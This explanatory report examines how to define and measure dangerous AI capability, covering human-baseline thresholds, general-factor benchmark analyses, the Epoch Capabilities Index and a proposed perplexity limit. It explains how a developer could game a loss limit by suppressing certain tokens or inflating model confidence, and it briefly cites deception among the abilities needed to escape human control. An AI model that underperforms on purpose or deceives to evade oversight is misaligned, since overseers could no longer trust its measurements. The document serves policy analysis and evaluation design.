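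Smaller teams of AI agents have already done difficult mathematical work. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the human proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. The agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The work uncovered 34 noteworthy problems in the published record that needed fixing and produced a new result.

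Dozens of Claude agents finished a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. People had expected such a proof to take years.

These proofs harmed nobody, but they show that a large team of agents can stay organised for weeks on a task that splits into many parts, as long as a computer can check each part. They aren't clear examples of the group ability that Tomašev and colleagues have in mind, because a single agent might have done the same job with more time. Some hacking also splits into parts that a computer can check. Epoch AI notes that many defenders can search for software flaws in parallel, and presumably attackers can too.

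### How each definition would have done

In most of these cases, nobody ran the tests that a given definition requires. The verdicts marked "inferred" are judgements about what those tests would have shown. The others rest on what developers and evaluators did.

| Case | Human checklist | Human-performance thresholds | Species-neutral measure | Effect-based definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-discovery software | Missed (inferred): it had almost none of the listed abilities | Missed (inferred): there was apparently no threshold for such software | Missed (inferred): its general ability was very low | Warned late: the company asked about harm when the software was already in use |
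| Biological design models | Missed (inferred): no item covers designing DNA or proteins | Missed (inferred): scientists compare them with nature and earlier software | Missed (inferred): they are strong in one field only | Warned for Evo 2, whose developers left out some data. Missed (inferred) for eight open tools rated red |
| Mythos Preview | Missed (inferred): no item tests hacking | Warned: tests graded by human skill had shown a rise since 2023 | Warned late (inferred): the general index didn't single out hacking, and the hacking index came out in June | Warned: Anthropic restricted access because of the damage that hackers could do |
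| Teams of agents | Missed (inferred): published scores are for single models | Warned late (inferred): the comparison with years of human work came after the team had finished | Missed (inferred): the indexes rank models, not teams | Missed (inferred): a harmless proof gives no reason to test for harm |

The checklist does worst, but all four of its verdicts are inferred, and the one for Mythos Preview is disputable. Such a capable general model would probably have scored well on many items, and a regulator who treated any high total as a warning would have been warned, but the total would not have pointed to hacking. GPT-5 had already earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing in 2025, so those items could not show further improvement.

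Defenders of an effect-based definition could also object to the verdict on teams, because a definition of danger shouldn't apply to a harmless proof. They'd be right about the proof, but a team that can produce it could presumably do other long jobs, and an effect-based definition won't cover that ability until someone tests a team on a hazardous task.

### Why the misses may matter less than they seem

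The table counts a chemistry program and a hacking model equally, which favours the argument from animal minds. Evidence of serious danger is weakest for the systems least like people. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had a list of molecules, and the makers of the phages had viruses that infect bacteria. Both still needed experts to turn a design into anything physical. At a meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some participants thought biological design tools might extend what sophisticated users can do, while several emphasised that general language models could help a much wider range of people.

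Much of the recent worry about biology concerns general models, which learn mostly from human writing. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that these models can already guide motivated users. The evidence is strongest for work on a computer. On a test of specialised laboratory troubleshooting, the best model scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own areas. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which novices using language models were 4.16 times as accurate on digital tasks as novices with only the internet. But the large 2025 laboratory trial found no significant improvement in the physical work.

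All those results come from comparing models with people, and the comparisons revealed something concerning. A human-performance threshold therefore seems to work fairly well for the kind of system most people worry about.

Bengio and colleagues also give the checklist some support. They expect that an AI system would need a range of abilities to escape human control, including long-term planning, deception, persuasion and predicting what people believe. That range is closer to a full human profile than to the flaw-finder's.

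This evidence makes a good case that comparison with humans has not yet missed a catastrophic capability. The case is weaker for the future, because narrow tools and general models are starting to be used together. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, is mostly about agents that use biological design tools. Chan and colleagues give the example of a language-model system that planned gene-editing experiments, which junior researchers then carried out successfully. If an agent can operate a specialised tool, the tool's user needs less skill. The combination may be dangerous even if the tool would score close to zero on a checklist and the agent, tested alone, would be worse than the tool at designing proteins.

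Thresholds based on human ability may also fail for general models. In November 2026, Mowshowitz doubted that existing biology tests would catch a step change in capability in advance. He expects such a change when someone works out how to get around the weaknesses that now hold models back. A user could discover how to do this months after the developer had finished testing.

This is more plausible because teams in Anthropic's biology exercise had significant practical problems while using Mythos 5.2, and the company thought some of them came from the product and its tools, not necessarily from the model's ability. A low result could partly reflect clumsy software, which someone could improve without training a new model. The rise in hacking is only partly reassuring here. Evaluators can run thousands of simulated break-ins and see at once whether they worked, but each biology exercise takes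 experts days, so there are far fewer chances to notice a change.

### A record that would settle it

These four cases can't settle the question, partly because each became well known for something surprising. To build a fair record, evaluators would write down what each definition implied about every important new system, including narrow tools and teams of agents, before its release, and then track what the system turned out to be able to do. The tracking matters because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, a dangerous capability could go undetected until a model is already in use. AISI's hacking tests already provide parts of such a record, and RAND's planned observatory could extend it to biological tools.

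It would take quite a few cases. If a definition has caught all n dangerous systems in the record, the highest miss rate m that still fits the evidence at the usual 5% level is given by

(1 − m)^n = 0.05.

With four systems, m is about 53%, so a perfect record would be compatible with missing half of such systems in the long run. With 30 systems, m is about 10%. These figures assume that the systems are independent. Successive models from one company aren't, so it would take more than 30 systems to bring m down to 10%.

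The record would also need to include false alarms, since a definition that flagged every system would never miss a dangerous one. RAND and its partner rated 28 of 57 tools (49%) red or amber. If only two or three of those 28 ever proved seriously hazardous, developers of the others could fairly object to a law that restricted them all.

The clearest evidence against the checklist would be a safe test, using harmless substitutes, in which a low-scoring system took people with ordinary skills through the hard part of a severe attack. Even two or three such cases would be enough to rule out treating low scores as reassuring. Evidence for the checklist would take longer to collect, because defenders need years of entries in which every confirmed hazard came from a system that already had a high score. Narrow tools and teams would also have to be tested just as hard as the well-known general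 models.

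## Does machine ability rise and fall as one quantity?

Testing every new system for every possible hazard would be slow and expensive. A regulator could skip much of that work if machine abilities rose and fell together. A model that was good at mathematics would then nearly always be good at programming, planning and hacking too, so almost any broad test, including a checklist of human abilities, would track danger tolerably well. If abilities can improve separately, a model can get much better at one hazardous task while its broad score barely changes, so each threat needs its own test.

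People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores across many such tests. The question is whether machines have a similar factor, and whether it extends to the abilities that could cause severe harm.

### How researchers look for the factor

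Researchers borrow the method from psychology, with AI models as the test takers, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then work out how strongly each pair of columns correlates. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation among the models. If there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, this first component's share of the variation is

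share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

If every pair of four benchmarks has a correlation of 0.9, the first principal component explains 92.5% of the variance in scores. If the correlation is 0.4, it explains 55%. It would explain 25% even if the benchmarks were unrelated, so a large share is weaker evidence of a common ability when there are only a few tests. Researchers often run the same analysis on random data to check that the component isn't due to chance.

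### From three factors to one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Models that were good at comprehension tended to be good at the other two, but the link between reasoning and language modelling was too weak to distinguish from zero. Models trained to follow instructions were better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, which suggests that developers can raise one ability at the expense of another. The sample was small and the statistical fit was poor, but a second method better suited to small samples gave much the same factors.

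A year later, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found one dominant component, roughly a weighted average of scores on all their benchmarks. Within each family of models, it rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler benchmarks, using a formula fitted only to weaker models. This is good evidence that a few broad measures can predict an ability they don't test directly.

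Analyses from 2026 also find a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) has the largest sample of models in the table below, while Krakauer's smaller sample covers several generations.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by the first component, about 97% by the first three |
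| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026 | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |

The number of factors an analysis finds depends partly on which tests it includes. The 2023 analysis included four tests of language modelling, the ability that instruction training seemed to harm. Neither Ruan and colleagues nor Krakauer used any. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results to analyses that don't meet the method's preconditions, such as having tests that cover most of the relevant abilities. It adds that machines may need a different range of tests than people do.

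### Release dates and model size

Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a sample that mixes old and new models will show strong correlations between benchmarks, whatever the cause. Krakauer estimated how each benchmark's scores rose over time and subtracted that trend. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the factor remained.

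The correlation between models' scores on different benchmarks may be weakening, though. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. By then, developers had begun to release models that reason at length before answering. The later group contains only four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

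Krakauer also removed the general factor from five benchmarks and found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24. This negative average comes mostly from the arithmetic, so it is little evidence that models trade one ability off against another. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the factor, so removing it leaves each model with five scores that add up to about zero. Five equally variable scores that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and PhD-level science still had a correlation of 0.59 after the factor was removed, so those two abilities seem to share something beyond the general factor.

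Size is another possible explanation for the dominant factor. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this factor is often a proxy for a model's number of weights. The factor disappeared when a statistical model treated size separately from ability, and that model predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than one that mixed the two.

If the factor is mostly size, a broad score may still be useful to a regulator, because it would warn of danger as long as larger models were also better at hazardous tasks. But it would add little to knowing a model's size, and would be a poor guide to which of two equally large models was more dangerous.

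### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because models tend to rank in a similar order on different tests. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which is the same curve that psychologists use for people's ability:

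expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the curve's steepness. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the published results, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, it should score 59% and 72%. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

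Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary and sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The newsletter's 11 November issue put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169. Within a week, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. On the curve above, models at 169 and 174 should both score over 99% on ARC-AGI, so distinguishing them requires harder benchmarks.

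*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that one number can't cleanly capture a model's capabilities, and uses one mainly for simplicity. This is a drawback in safety testing. Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 scores 95% on a hacking benchmark where the curve predicts 59%. If its other results fit the curve, its ECI will rise only a little and the formula will treat most of the extra 36 points as noise, even though a regulator needs to know about those points most.

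Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. Some would get no score, because the index includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10% and 90%. The flaw-finder would probably be left out for this reason.

### One cause or many

A general factor summarizes correlations, and several causes could produce it. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis of the data behind the index, the first component captures about half the variation. That component could be "deep", meaning one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, or "contingent", meaning the abilities are separate but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything.

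If the factor is deep, a company that makes its model better at programming will also make it better at hacking and biology, even if it doesn't intend to. If the factor is contingent, a hazardous ability may stay low until someone trains for it, and may then rise without other abilities rising too.

The second component in Epoch AI's data slightly favours the contingent explanation. Models that score high on it are good at working through tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and the models' mathematics apparently improved less. But the component was only borderline statistically significant, and Epoch AI doesn't treat it as strong evidence.

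Psychologists have had a similar dispute since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed a general factor in human intelligence. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that correlations between test scores could arise because different tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. If there are 100 independent, equally important abilities and each test uses a random 50 of them, two tests will share about 25. Their scores will then have a correlation of about 0.5 (25/50), even though no single ability affects every test.

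Krakauer notes that researchers have found a general factor in mice too, and Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) extended the argument about correlation and cause to many other species. But a general factor found by comparing mice with other mice shows only that mice that do well on one task may do well on others. It doesn't show that a species that is better than mice at one task will be better at the rest. Young children, for example, outdid chimpanzees only on social problems.

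Language models are more like members of one species than like different species. Nearly all of them use the same basic design and learn from overlapping text. Finding a common factor in their abilities therefore gives little reason to expect that a model trained on DNA, such as Evo 2, would fit the same pattern. The sources don't describe the models in every sample, but the samples they do describe included no system of that kind.

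### Uneven abilities within a model

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025.

Leading models have done much worse at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, then revised their scores after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers were strongly confident in, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree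 with the recorded preference 77% of the time on these pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and two other leading models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 pairs, chance alone typically moves a score by about five points, so even 60% is only weak evidence of skill. Wang (2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*) reran the test in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and two others scored near chance.

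The test measures agreement with a group of researchers, who could be wrong. Baig and colleagues also think future models could close the gap, and Fable 5 already reached 69% on a separate set of 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Still, none of these results is close to the near-perfect score in mathematics.

Inventing a new method also remains hard for models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to discover a training technique as good as one that humans had published in a recent paper, which the models had never seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that technique's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about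 the technique. The test covers only one invention, so it can't show how often models would fail at others.

Routine office work falls in between. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on 11 tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles.

Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which top models do badly attract attention, which may make models look more uneven than they are. Percentages from different tests also have no common unit. A score of 60% on a test with two options per question is close to guessing, while 60% on FrontierMath would once have been astonishing. Calling a model's abilities uneven usually means comparing each one with what people can do.

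### How both findings can be true

A strong general factor can coexist with such an uneven profile, because the factor describes differences between models, while the profile describes differences among one model's abilities. Three invented models illustrate this.

| | Mathematics | Programming | Research judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 45 | 6 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 75 | 10 |

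Every pair of columns has a correlation of 1, so the first component explains all the variation. Yet Model 3 is strong at mathematics and very poor at research judgement. The analysis doesn't show this because it first rescales each column to have the same average and spread, which removes any difference in difficulty between the tests.

A test that every model fails also adds almost nothing to the analysis. If all the models are guessing on TASTE, their scores differ only by luck, so they won't correlate with scores on other tests. The same happens once every leading model gets nearly full marks on FrontierMath. The general factor therefore comes mostly from tests on which some models do well and others badly.

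So a regulator can infer from the factor that a model with a higher general score than another will probably be better at most of the things on which models differ. A high general score doesn't show that a model is good at everything.

### Whether the factor includes hazards

Suppose that a dangerous ability correlates with the general score at 0.73, the typical correlation between two of Epoch AI's benchmarks, and that both follow bell curves. About 16% of all models are then at least one standard deviation above average in the dangerous ability. Among models whose general score is exactly average, about 7% still are. Knowing that a model's general score is average therefore roughly halves the chance that it is this strong in the dangerous ability, which is useful but not enough to clear the model. With a correlation of 0.95, the share among average-scoring models would be less than 0.1%.

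It is hard to tell how closely hazardous abilities correlate with other abilities because few of these analyses include hazardous tasks. Ruan and colleagues' benchmarks cover areas such as general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, but none tests whether a model can break into a network or guide a beginner through laboratory work. The benchmarks Epoch AI started tracking in mid-2026 include cybersecurity among their subjects (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026), so the data on hacking should improve.

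People also choose the benchmarks, and developers train their models to do well on them. If every company works on the same list of tests, scores will rise together even when the abilities have nothing else in common. An ability that nobody is trying to improve or measure might not rise with the others.

The few direct comparisons from 2026 suggest that dangerous abilities follow general ability loosely. On Mowshowitz's reading, Claude Mythos Preview's seven-month jump in hacking hardly showed in its general score. GPT-6.2 Astra's general score was about five points above GPT-6 Astra's, but SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models on biology benchmarks and no distinct step up. The earlier models were already highly capable on those tests, so there may have been little room to improve.

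General ability and hacking ability have clearly risen together over the past three years, and a gap of seven months is small compared with that progress. A broad test is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models need close examination, but a much worse way to decide that a particular new model needs no hacking or biology tests, since a company may release several models in seven months.

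### What study would settle it

A convincing study would include hazardous tasks, with harmless substitutes where necessary. The researchers would choose the broad tests and the hazard tests before seeing any results, and keep the questions private. They would then calculate how well a model's general score predicts its score on each hazard test, after allowing for the model's release date and size.

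The sample would have to be large. If the correlation in 20 models is 0.9, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.96. With 100 models, it narrows to about 0.85 to 0.93. Nobody has 100 independent leading models from the same year, so researchers would need to add smaller models deliberately trained in different ways. They should also include biological design tools and other narrow systems, and report them separately, since the factor might hold among language models but nowhere else.

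Correlations alone couldn't distinguish a deep factor from a contingent one, so the study would also need an experiment. Researchers could train copies of one model on different harmless skills, such as mathematics, translation or writing, and test every copy for hazardous abilities before and after the training. If the hazard scores rose by similar amounts whichever skill a copy had learned, a limit on general ability would also restrain hazards that nobody had trained for. If each kind of training raised only the scores for hazards that resembled it, regulators would have to keep testing for each hazard separately.

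## Perplexity as a limit on AI development that uses no human baseline

AI companies could limit a model's general ability without comparing it to a person. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers agree on a limit to how well a model may predict text, and not go past it until they can understand and monitor AI better. Critics had checked the idea against real models within two weeks, so it is a more practical test of species-neutral measures than universal intelligence, which nobody can calculate exactly.

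### How loss and perplexity work

A language model works through text one token at a time. Before each token, it gives every possible next token a probability. Loss measures how low those probabilities were for the tokens that actually came next, and perplexity is another form of the same number:

L = −(ln q_1 + ln q_2 + … + ln q_N) / N

perplexity = e^L

N is the number of tokens in the text, and q_k is the probability the model gave to the real token at position k. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss is their average, 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

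OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the losses OpenAI made public. The conversions below assume natural logarithms, as is usual in the field.

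| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the real token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

These small differences apply to every token, so they compound over a passage. Over 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 gives the real text a probability about 3 million times as high as GPT-4 does (e^(100 × 0.15)).

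### From compression to a common limit

Pachocki's argument starts from the fact that a good predictor is also a good compressor. A compression program can use fewer bits for tokens to which a model assigned a high probability and more for those to which it assigned a low one. A token with a probability of one half needs one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth needs three. Code takes about 1.31 bits per token at GPT-4's loss and about 1.10 at a loss of 0.76, so the compressed file is about 16% smaller at the lower loss.

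Compressing text well requires knowing something about its subject. For example, the last line of a function that calculates income tax is easier to predict after working out what the function is for. Pachocki thinks that compression produces a model's intelligence, and that most other techniques "harness" what is already there. If he is right, progress in compression is the main source of surprising new abilities, and a measure of compression would track them even if nobody knew what they were.

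OpenAI's history gives the argument some support. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, reports Pachocki's view that ordinary benchmarks quickly lose their usefulness as models improve, while perplexity has stayed informative. Writing out intermediate steps became productive at GPT-4's level, and losses below 0.8 coincided with major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. But this is one company's record, and OpenAI was improving its other training methods over the same period, so it is unclear from the timing how much of the gain came from lower loss.

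Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, doesn't know what they will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Abu-Fadel points out that Pachocki doesn't specify the first limit or who would check that companies kept to it.

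Pachocki also concedes four weaknesses, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list in their assessment for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

- Companies' figures are hard to compare.
- A loss value is remote from the kind of test result that a developer can act on.
- Loss misses advances that come after pretraining.
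- Nobody knows the floor, meaning the lowest loss that any model could reach.

The floor matters because some text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable loss (0.06 out of 0.16). If the floor were 0.30, the same step would remove only 13% (0.06 out of 0.46). Whether the step is large or small therefore depends on the floor.

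### A limit "relative to people"

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its co-founder Greg Brockman said in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes a second principle, that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive threshold. Downes notes that Altman and Brockman refer to perplexity as the way to measure progress, and dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

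The stated aim compares AI with people, but perplexity includes no human score. A loss of 0.70 doesn't correspond to the work of a novice, an expert or a whole company. A model could stay above 0.70 and still overtake people at most jobs through better training later on. To connect the limit to the aim, OpenAI would have to test models near 0.70 against people. It would then be setting the threshold by human performance and using loss as a convenient substitute.

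Altman and Brockman want people to stay in control, so they may care less about who performs better than about who has the final say. In that case they need a definition based on effects, because control also depends on what the system can access and whether people can overrule it. A loss limit could still help, but someone would have to show that the models it permits leave people in control.

Using no human baseline has an advantage. Measuring loss requires no volunteers, so a developer can do it during pretraining and continue after models have surpassed all humans.

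### The same loss with different abilities

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December and published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures from Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose developers had agreed never to train a model with a loss below 0.89.

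| Model | Loss | Index score | Under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The first three models' scores span 22 points, with almost no change in loss. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

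A defender of the limit can reply that o3 owed its score to reinforcement learning, and that GPT-4.5 might have beaten it after the same training. On this view, loss measures how good a starting point a model is, and stopping GPT-4.5 would have prevented something stronger than o3. This is compatible with Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower limit on what a model can do but not an upper one. If Kaplan is right, a low loss is a reason to expect considerable ability, but a model with a high loss could also be very capable.

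OpenAI's longer record shows that models can improve substantially while loss stays steady. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and from models that reason at length. A limit of 0.85 adopted in 2023 would apparently have allowed all of it. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so the same limit would have mattered a great deal in 2026.

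Kaplan also expects companies to respond to a limit on pretraining. They could train smaller models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the post warns "may be a more dangerous path". 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. This supports the worry that more reinforcement learning can mean more mistakes in what it rewards. It doesn't show that a model with weaker pretraining and more reinforcement learning would be more dangerous overall than the model the company would have built without the limit.

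Pachocki's limits could include other measurements, so companies might restrict reinforcement learning too. Kaplan would add a score for general ability after all training, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would catch o3, but someone would again have to choose benchmarks, and measuring the pace of research would again require a comparison with what people achieved without AI.

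### How tokens change the score

Companies use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, and loss per token depends on how many tokens the text is cut into. Two models could therefore predict a 1,000-character piece of code equally well, each with a total loss of 230, but have different losses per token.

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
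| Model B | 320 | 0.72 | 0.23 |

A limit of 0.80 per token would allow Model A and stop Model B, although both assigned the whole text the same probability. Model B's score is lower only because its tokenizer divides the same total among more tokens.

Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would place Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. The same problem may affect OpenAI's graph, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for the change.

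Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this part of the problem, because the text has the same number of characters whichever tokenizer a company uses. In the example, both models score 0.23. People who defended the proposal online correctly told Davidmanheim that such an adjustment would be easy. Davidmanheim complained that OpenAI should have worked out a fair rule before asking competitors to discuss it.

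Counting characters doesn't make losses comparable if the texts differ. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, and one company's code may be more repetitive than the other's. Kaplan therefore thinks only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues believe a third party could fairly easily make a shared set of texts. The companies' losses could then be compared directly, if the third party kept the texts secret and had access to every company's models as they were before later training.

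### Why a company might want a worse score

On an ordinary benchmark, a company gains by scoring well, so evaluators worry that it has trained its model on the answers. A limit on loss reverses the incentive, because a company near the limit would benefit from a model that seems worse at predicting text than it is.

One way to evade a perplexity limit would be to make a model give almost no probability to any token containing the letter Z. Larsen and colleagues and Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, both point out that a model that never produced the letter could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity. A milder version would be enough. Suppose that such tokens make up one in every 1,000, and that the model gives each of them a probability of 10^(−100). Each one adds 230 to the total loss, so together they raise the average loss per token by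 0.23. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then have a measured loss of 0.93, worse than GPT-4's.

An auditor who looked at the loss on individual tokens would notice this at once. Overconfidence is a less obvious method. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a model that answers yes-or-no questions with the same confidence each time. If a is the share it gets right and c is its confidence, then

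L = −a · ln c − (1 − a) · ln(1 − c).

A model that is right 80% of the time and 80% confident has a loss of 0.50. A model that is right 85% of the time but 99% confident has a loss of 0.70, because confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. A rule against models with a loss below 0.60 would therefore stop the less accurate model and allow the more accurate one. A developer could deliberately get a model past the limit by inflating its confidence, without changing which answer it prefers.

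Auditors could also correct for inflated confidence. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training methods and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the company has hidden. The researchers are less sure about changes that have a legitimate purpose. For example, if a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once, the model's ordinary loss may rise even though the company did not intend to cheat. The rule would have to specify what counts as cheating.

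How serious this problem is depends on whether other measures are harder to game. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a company could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the company cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be trivial but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to game. On either view, someone other than the developer must inspect the model.

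### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. The sample was 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model in a way that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, then fitted a straight-line formula:

index score = a + b × loss + d × release date.

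Here a, b and d are estimated from the data, and d measures how much newer models gain at equal loss. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so the gain at fixed loss was 52% as large (interval 35% to 75%).

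If those rates held under a limit, a 20-point gain would take about 2.9 years instead of 1.5. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, but doesn't see this as a reason to reject one, because half speed might be right.

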